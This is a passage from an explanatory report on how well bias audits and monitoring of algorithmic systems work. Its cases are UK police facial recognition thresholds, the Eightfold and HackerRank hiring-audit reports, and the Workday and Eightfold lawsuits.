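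#### Which thresholds the laboratory tested

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for five thresholds between 0.70 and 0.90.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly police custody photographs with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the person, so any face the software returned was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one face:

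| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Most news coverage used figures from the 0.80 row, where 0.1% of searches for white women returned a wrong face and searches for Black women were almost 100 times as likely to do so. At the 0.70 threshold, searches for Black women were only about five times as likely to return a wrong face, but the rates were much higher, at 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women. The ratio shrank while the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 57, so an auditor should publish the rates themselves.

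The ratios at 0.80 are also imprecise because white subjects had very few false positives. The standard error of their 0.04% rate is as large as the rate itself. The difference between white subjects and the other two groups is still far too big to be due to chance.

At 0.90 the software returned no wrong faces, but it missed more of the right ones. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

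A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated the results at 0.70 if the people police searched for had the same mix of race and sex as the people they arrest. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked wrong suggestions, compared with 69% and 29% for white men.

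#### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published these results in December 2025. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

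The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. That drop is far larger than the laboratory results suggest, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory reduced the share of true matches found by only seven percentage points. The laboratory photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, although the lighting varied. Blurry CCTV images probably score lower even when the match is right, so a high threshold would discard more good leads in practice.

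The forces' complaint was therefore plausible, but the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads they lost, because some of the missing results were people who had nothing to do with the crime. To tell the good leads from the rest, the police would have had to record what became of each lead under both thresholds, and they used the higher one for only about a month.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. A later figure also suggests a low threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article about an official inspection,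 reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, though better pictures could also have raised that share.

#### Human review as the safeguard

The Home Office relies on people to catch the software's mistakes. An operator and an investigating officer must both examine any match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. Police guidance treats a match as a lead to follow up. After the test results, the police reissued their training and guidance.

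Nobody had measured whether this review removes the bias. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software but excluded the operators' judgment. According to the police chiefs' documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025. That is some reassurance, but it depends on forces noticing and reporting their own errors, and it leaves out people whom officers questioned and released.

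Careful review can prevent most false leads and still leave the disparity in place. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for white people and 10,000 for Black people, none of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returns wrong faces in about four of the searches for white people and 550 of those for Black people. If reviewers reject 95% of the wrong results in both groups, about 28 searches for Black people still produce a false lead, and probably none for white people. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be more accurate with the faces that the software confuses most often.

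The review was not always careful either. The police inspectorate HMICFRS examined these searches at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some didn't make enough further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

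These findings contradict the claim that officers always seek other evidence, though they don't show how often review fails. The same inspectorate had earlier increased the pressure to search. In 2025, months after police chiefs learned of the bias, it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

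#### The replacement algorithm and the regulators

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same set of volunteers' photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, it can run at settings that give high accuracy with no significant differences between groups. This is an improvement if police use those settings. But the Home Office adds that police may later change the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy", which is how they lowered the threshold in 2024. It also promises to monitor how the system treats different groups in use.

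Upgrading the software might have reduced the bias sooner. Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out. The company told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that later versions had significantly reduced the bias, but the laboratory's results cover only version 5.5.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias about a week before the public did. The ICO's deputy commissioner said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO's audits were unlikely to uncover the problem. The ICO (2025) gave South Wales and Gwent police a high level of assurance after an audit that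 covered matters such as training and data retention but did not assess the technology in detail.

In August 2026 the ICO published the lessons from its audits of five police forces. It made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. One area the recommendations covered was checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias. The inspectors complained in November that the UK has no comprehensive law on police use of facial recognition. A week earlier, the government had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

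### A monitoring routine

Amsterdam and the British police both had test results to act on. An owner that wants to catch such problems reliably needs a schedule and limits that it sets before launch. For an agency that screens several hundred applications a month, a reasonable schedule might be:

| What to recompute | How often | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of applicants and of flags | Monthly | A sudden shift that nobody can explain within two weeks |
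| Wrong flags in each group, as a share of the group and of people with valid applications | Quarterly, using all results since the last change to the system | The gap exceeds the agreed limit and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| How often reviewers reject a wrong flag, by group | Quarterly | Reviewers miss more than the agreed share in any group |
| The full test from before launch | Before any change to the model, threshold or application form | The changed system fails, in which case it doesn't go live |
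| Share of flags with a recorded reason and outcome | Monthly | Too many records are missing to calculate the other figures |

The second row requires a random sample of applications that the software did not flag. For the third row, the agency can mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. For example, a police force could insert pairs of photographs of different people who look alike and count how often operators accept them as a match.

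The agency shouldn't stop using the system every time a figure moves. If it tests six comparisons every month and raises an alarm for any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time, a fair system will set off three or four alarms a year on average. Combining results over several months reduces the problem, and so does setting a lower threshold that prompts an investigation but not a shutdown.

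Reaching certainty can take too long, though. If software wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the agency would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the gap from luck. At the pace of Amsterdam's pilot, that would take a year or more. In the meantime, the agency can have the software score applications without showing staff the results, and have investigators check a sample. This is close to what Amsterdam did before its pilot, and it produces evidence without exposing anyone to a wrongful investigation.

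A serious enough suspicion can also justify a pause by itself. Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Rules for restarting a system matter as much as those for stopping it. The police forces that wanted more leads got the old threshold back within a month. The system's owner can prevent this by giving the decision to someone who doesn't depend on the system's output, and by requiring a new test and a published reason before anyone loosens a setting.

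The owner also has to decide in advance what process will replace the system during a stop, and measure that process in the same way. For Smart Check, investigators would have had to check a random sample of the caseworkers' decisions each quarter, including applications the caseworkers had let through.

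## Reading an audit report and what it proves

Outsiders rarely see the monitoring data that a system's owner collects. Job applicants and employers shopping for software usually see a published audit report instead, often with the word "pass" near the top. How much a pass proves depends on who ran the tests, which data they used, and what the auditor checked.

### Eightfold's 2026 audit

Eightfold sells software that scores how well a candidate fits a job, from zero to five stars in half-star steps. Recruiters can use the scores to rank candidates. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that the model passed all three parts of an audit for Local Law 144: disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The auditor was BABL AI, the Iowa firm that also audited HackerRank's plagiarism detector.

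Eightfold ran the bias test itself in January 2026, on applications from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the results:

| Group | Applications | Scored at or above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,435,471 | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 13,381,312 | 60.5% | 0.962 |
| Hispanic applicants | 2,120,351 | 67.2% | 1.000 |
| Black applicants | 2,246,235 | 64.8% | 0.965 |
| Asian applicants | 4,880,107 | 63.0% | 0.938 |
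| Hispanic women | 1,247,002 | 70.5% | 1.000 |
| White men | 2,282,433 | 62.2% | 0.882 |
| Asian women | 1,643,219 | 62.1% | 0.880 |

Every ratio is above 0.8, but there are too many applications for chance to explain the gaps. If Asian women's applications had reached the median as often as Hispanic women's, about 138,000 more of them would have reached it. The table can't show the cause of this gap. The model may score Asian women lower than equally qualified candidates, or Asian women may apply more often for jobs where everyone scores low.

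#### How much is missing

The table covers a minority of the applications. Eightfold left out 75.0 million (76% of the total) because it didn't know the applicant's sex and 85.6 million (85% of the total) because it didn't know their race.

A modest difference among the missing applicants could change the result. Suppose that 85% of each racial group's applications have no label, and that unlabelled Hispanic applicants score as well as labelled ones. If only 51% of unlabelled Black applicants reached the median, instead of 64.8%, the impact ratio for Black applicants would be 0.79. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

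The totals are also hard to reconcile. Eightfold refers to more than 29 million assessments with self-declared demographic data, while its tables account for about 25.3 million.

#### Which jobs and settings

Eightfold's summary combines all employers and jobs, so it can hide a gap in one job, and an employer can't use it to learn how the model treats applicants for its own vacancies. Eightfold's document library, *Campbells Technical Docs*, also lists a separate audit of Morgan Stanley's use of the model. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* covers six months of applications for jobs in the New York area, but it tests only the five job profiles with the most applications and leaves out the rest.

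Audit results also depend on the tool's settings. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on the previous year's audit of the same Eightfold model, explains that employers can calibrate the job requirements, which can change the scores. Eightfold ran that year's test without any specific calibration, so the test didn't cover heavily calibrated versions of the model.

New York City's formula counts scores above the median, but Eightfold's 2026 summary counts scores at or above it. With only 11 possible scores, many applications will fall exactly on the median. Suppose the median is three stars. In group X, 40% of applications score higher and 25% score exactly three, while in group Y the figures are 30% and 33%. The impact ratio is 0.97 if scores at the median are counted and 0.75 if they aren't. The 2025 report describes the measure as the share above the median and gives very similar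 rates, so one of the two descriptions may be loosely worded. Eightfold could show which measure it used by publishing how many applications in each group received each score.

#### What "pass" was measured against

BABL AI's 2025 report lists its criteria, which mostly concern whether the company has produced suitable evidence. The company must describe its data, calculate the required ratios and show that the calculations are accurate. If a ratio is below 0.8, the company must provide "a justification based on the potential sources of such outcome". A tool with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore pass if the auditor accepted the explanation.

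In the governance part, the auditor checks whether somebody is accountable for bias, has defined duties and has carried them out. For the risk assessment in 2026, BABL AI looked at screenshots of Eightfold's risk register and meeting minutes, and heard from the staff who maintain the register. These checks are reasonable, but a company with a diligent committee can still have a biased model.

Even the required arithmetic may contain errors. In the 2025 report, 62.4% of women's applications and 59.9% of men's scored above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.960, but the report lists 0.932. It also lists 50.9 million applications with unknown sex or race, although race is unknown for 60.3 million. The smaller number probably refers to applications that lack both. BABL AI passed that part of the audit, including the criterion on accurate calculations.

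Eightfold's 2026 summary states that women scored higher than men in every racial group, but in its own table, 62.1% of Asian women's applications reached the median, compared with 64.1% of Asian men's. The summary therefore misdescribes the group with the lowest ratio. None of these errors pushes a ratio below 0.8, but they show that a reader who checks the figures can find mistakes that both the company and the auditor missed.

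#### What the numbers support

Among applicants who stated their sex and race, there was no large gap between groups across all employers combined. This is some evidence that the model did not mark down every Black or female applicant, since that would probably have produced much lower ratios.

A buyer can't conclude from the audit that the model is fair for a particular job, or that it is fair when a recruiter reads only the highest-scoring candidates. The results also don't show whether highly rated candidates do the job better. The audit didn't cover age or disability, and Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as "bias-free".

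### Checking a company's tests or measuring outcomes

BABL AI's opinion on HackerRank is an example of an audit that reviews a company's own testing. HackerRank chose the data and calculated the results in May 2023. BABL AI then inspected documents, interviewed employees, observed some of the analysis and looked at samples of the data. It signed its opinion 14 months after the test.

The opinion is that HackerRank's testing and results met BABL AI's criteria "in all material respects". This describes the testing, so a reader who takes it as a judgment of the plagiarism detector will overestimate what the opinion proves. According to the letter, the data were limited in quantity and quality, but this did not change the opinion.

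An auditor remeasuring the outcomes would start from HackerRank's raw records, decide how to group the applicants, and recalculate the rates. That would probably have exposed the contradictory tables for Black, white and Asian applicants. It would also have caught a smaller mistake in the impact ratio for Black applicants, which the report lists as 0.866. The software cleared 76.2% of Black applicants and 86.0% of Hispanic applicants, so the ratio should be 0.886.

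BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* defends the review method as cheaper and quicker than having auditors do the tests themselves. It also spares the company from connecting the auditor to its systems. BABL AI borrowed the approach from financial auditing, where accountants check a company's books instead of writing them. The comparison is fair up to a point, but financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply, while BABL AI acknowledges in its own letters that no generally accepted standards exist for auditing algorithms.

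The firm openly acknowledges the main weakness, that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without the auditors noticing. A company can also make results look better without lying, by being selective.

Measuring outcomes afresh also has limits. Researchers who analysed pymetrics' application records couldn't see who got a job, and an auditor who recalculates HackerRank's rates would have no reliable labels for race. But the auditor can question the company's choices and test alternatives.

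#### The same verdict on thinner evidence

A second audit from 2026, Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias*, covers software that interviews candidates and helps assess their answers. BABL AI passed the software in the same three parts as the matching model, but with far less data, so readers can tell little about the evidence from a pass alone.

The results for sex come from 1,645 real applicants. Eightfold didn't have enough data on race, so it had a language model play the candidates, using 12 personas and names associated with each group. There were 238 synthetic interviews per racial group, and the impact ratios ranged from 0.963 to 1.

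The synthetic interviews can show whether the interviewing software reacts to a name, but not how it treats the answers that real people from each group give, because the same language model produced all the answers. If a real applicant's dialect or way of telling a story lowers the score, the synthetic interviews are unlikely to reveal it.

Eightfold also tested age, which Local Law 144 doesn't require. Applicants over 40 reached the median more often than younger ones (80.2% versus 72.3%). But only 121 of the 2,880 applicants were over 40, and Eightfold had inferred everyone's age. This is mildly reassuring, but far too little evidence to settle a dispute. Eightfold clearly labels the synthetic and inferred data, so readers can judge the result for themselves.

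### Independence and access

Even under New York City's independence rules, the company being audited can choose and pay its auditor. BABL AI, an auditor, says its fees don't depend on its opinion. That removes the most obvious incentive to approve a client, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client, because the law requires a new audit every year and a disappointed client can hire someone else.

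BABL AI asks prospective clients about their testing before an audit and gives guidance to those who aren't ready. This probably improves the tests. It also means a company likely to fail may never enter the audit, so a long list of passes wouldn't show that most hiring software is sound.

The client often influences the scope as well. Pymetrics gave its auditors source code and data, but the contract kept them from testing combinations of race and sex. The accounting firm PwC commissioned an audit of its own hiring tool, and the audit finished in May 2026. PwC's *Independent bias audit* reports selection rates for the categories in Local Law 144, but PwC reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover the tool.

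#### The dispute over HireVue

HireVue's auditor in 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), had much narrower access and worked from documents and interviews. Such a review can uncover a risk that the developers overlooked. For instance, a disability advocate might point out that a recorded interview disadvantages people who stammer. But ORCAA didn't test the models, so it couldn't measure how often the assessment disadvantaged them.

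Brookings says HireVue's press release misrepresented the audit. HireVue required readers to accept a nondisclosure agreement before seeing the audit document, so a reader who found a discrepancy might have been unable to quote the passage that proved it.

Companies still make broader claims than their auditors do. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, which covers the pymetrics assessments Harver now owns, says BABL AI's audit ensures "that our tools are fair and unbiased". BABL AI's reports on Eightfold and HackerRank both state that the audit did not certify the system as bias-free. A buyer should read the auditor's scope section before the company's summary, and has reason for doubt if the company refuses to share the full report.

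### What an audit is worth in law

A published audit can satisfy Local Law 144, but it doesn't protect a company from a discrimination claim. California's employment regulations treat anti-bias testing as evidence. A court can consider whether the company tested at all, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were, and how the company responded.

Eightfold's audit of its matching model would count as reasonably recent, but it would hardly help an employer accused of rejecting older applicants, because it didn't cover age. HackerRank's would be weaker evidence, because the company inferred the labels and the test was already more than a year old. An audit could even help the applicant if it showed a low ratio that the employer ignored.

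Connecticut has a similar rule. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026, employers there can't use software's involvement in a decision as a defense. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but doesn't have to.

#### Mobley v. Workday

In the most prominent US lawsuit over hiring software, the court has not yet considered whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and three other named plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies.

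On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims against Workday go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday could be directly liable under California law for its part in the screening, even when the applicants live elsewhere. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add it. At this stage a judge decides whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are.

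An earlier order matters more for audits. On 29 May, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had advertised its testing in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests in public didn't waive the privilege.

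Workday can therefore keep those results private while telling reporters, as quoted in Claims Journal, that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The order may not cover the data behind published audits. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data used in its bias audits, which Maatman and colleagues do not mention.

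In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The company also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

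If that is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. But most people who apply for many jobs get plenty of rejections, so similar outcomes don't show that rejection rates were equal. Measuring the effect on older applicants would require their ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include them. New York's audits wouldn't fill that gap either. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

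#### The case against Eightfold

The lawsuit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns secrecy and doesn't depend on showing bias. The plaintiffs sued in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI hiring platform faces FCRA class action over data use* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's candidate profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that lets people see and correct files that companies compile about them.

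The *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint* alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and gives applicants no meaningful chance to review or dispute the result. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (quoted in National Law Review). Eightfold (2025) lists the model's inputs as résumés, applications, employers' records and, for some customers, career information from LinkedIn.

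The plaintiffs' claims remain allegations, and in April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the act doesn't apply to software that analyses information for employers' internal use.

BABL AI's audit has almost no bearing on this dispute. The plaintiffs could win even if every impact ratio is correct, since a ratio doesn't show where the data came from or whether an applicant could correct mistakes in the data. A win also wouldn't show that the model discriminates.

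### Do audits mainly give companies cover?

Critics of audits argue that they let a company buy a reassuring label, and the evidence for this is strong. HireVue and Harver both claimed more for an audit than its scope justified, and a researcher on the pymetrics study suspected that buyers take the word "audited" at face value. The Workday order also gives companies a reason not to publish their results, because future plaintiffs can use published figures, whereas a company that tests under its lawyers' direction may be able to advertise the tests and withhold the results.

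Outsiders can use published numbers to find problems that nobody would otherwise see. From Eightfold's tables, readers could work out how many applicants were missing and see that Asian women had the lowest scoring rate. The researchers who collected New York's audits found identical results on several employers' websites because those employers had to post them. Without publication, Eightfold and these employers could have just said that they test for bias.

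Both arguments are right, because the verdict helps a company deflect criticism while the tables give critics something to check. That is a good reason to keep requiring publication and to add results to the tables for each job and for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Readers would lose very little if the word "pass" were banned from the summary.

### Questions to ask

Before buying the software, an employer should ask the vendor:

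- Did the test cover jobs like ours, with the settings and cut-off we plan to use?
- Can we read the auditor's full report and see the number of applicants in each group?
- What did you change because of the results?

A regulator should ask the auditor:

- Did you recalculate the results from the raw records, or review the company's calculations?
- Who decided what you could examine and publish?
- How did the software treat applicants whose race or sex was unknown?

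An applicant should ask the employer:

- Did this software score my application, and what information did it use?
- Does the audit cover this job and the trait I'm concerned about, such as my age or disability?
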